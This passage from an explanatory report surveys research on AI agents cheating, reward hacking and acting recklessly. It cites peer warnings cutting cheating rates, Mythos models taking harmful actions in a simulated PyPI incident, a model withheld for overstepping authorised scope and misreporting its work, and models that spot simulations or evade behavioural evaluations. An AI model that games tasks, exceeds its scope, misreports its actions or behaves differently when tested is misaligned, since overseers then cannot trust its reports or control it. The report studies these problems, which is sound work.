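Warnings from other agents worked better in Vaid's experiments than METR's instructions did with o3. When the record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But the warnings had to come before the cheat was accepted. Once the record showed it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

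Training can reduce violations too. Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach good conduct made a model less prone to the biased reasoning seen in the incidents. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all severe incidents with Mythos Preview came from earlier internal versions of the model, although Anthropic did not consider the final version free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

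Progress has not been steady, however. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that Claude 3.7 cheated more than both its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and the later Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These two norms are among the simplest that an agent at work has to follow, and the model presumably knew them at least as well as its predecessor did.

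It is also hard to tell how far the improvements in tests carry over to real work. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. They might behave better in a real system, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Ordinary tests can miss misalignment altogether. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect in Hacker-Opus using standard behavioural evaluations, even though the model took part in every one of their simulated cyberattacks.
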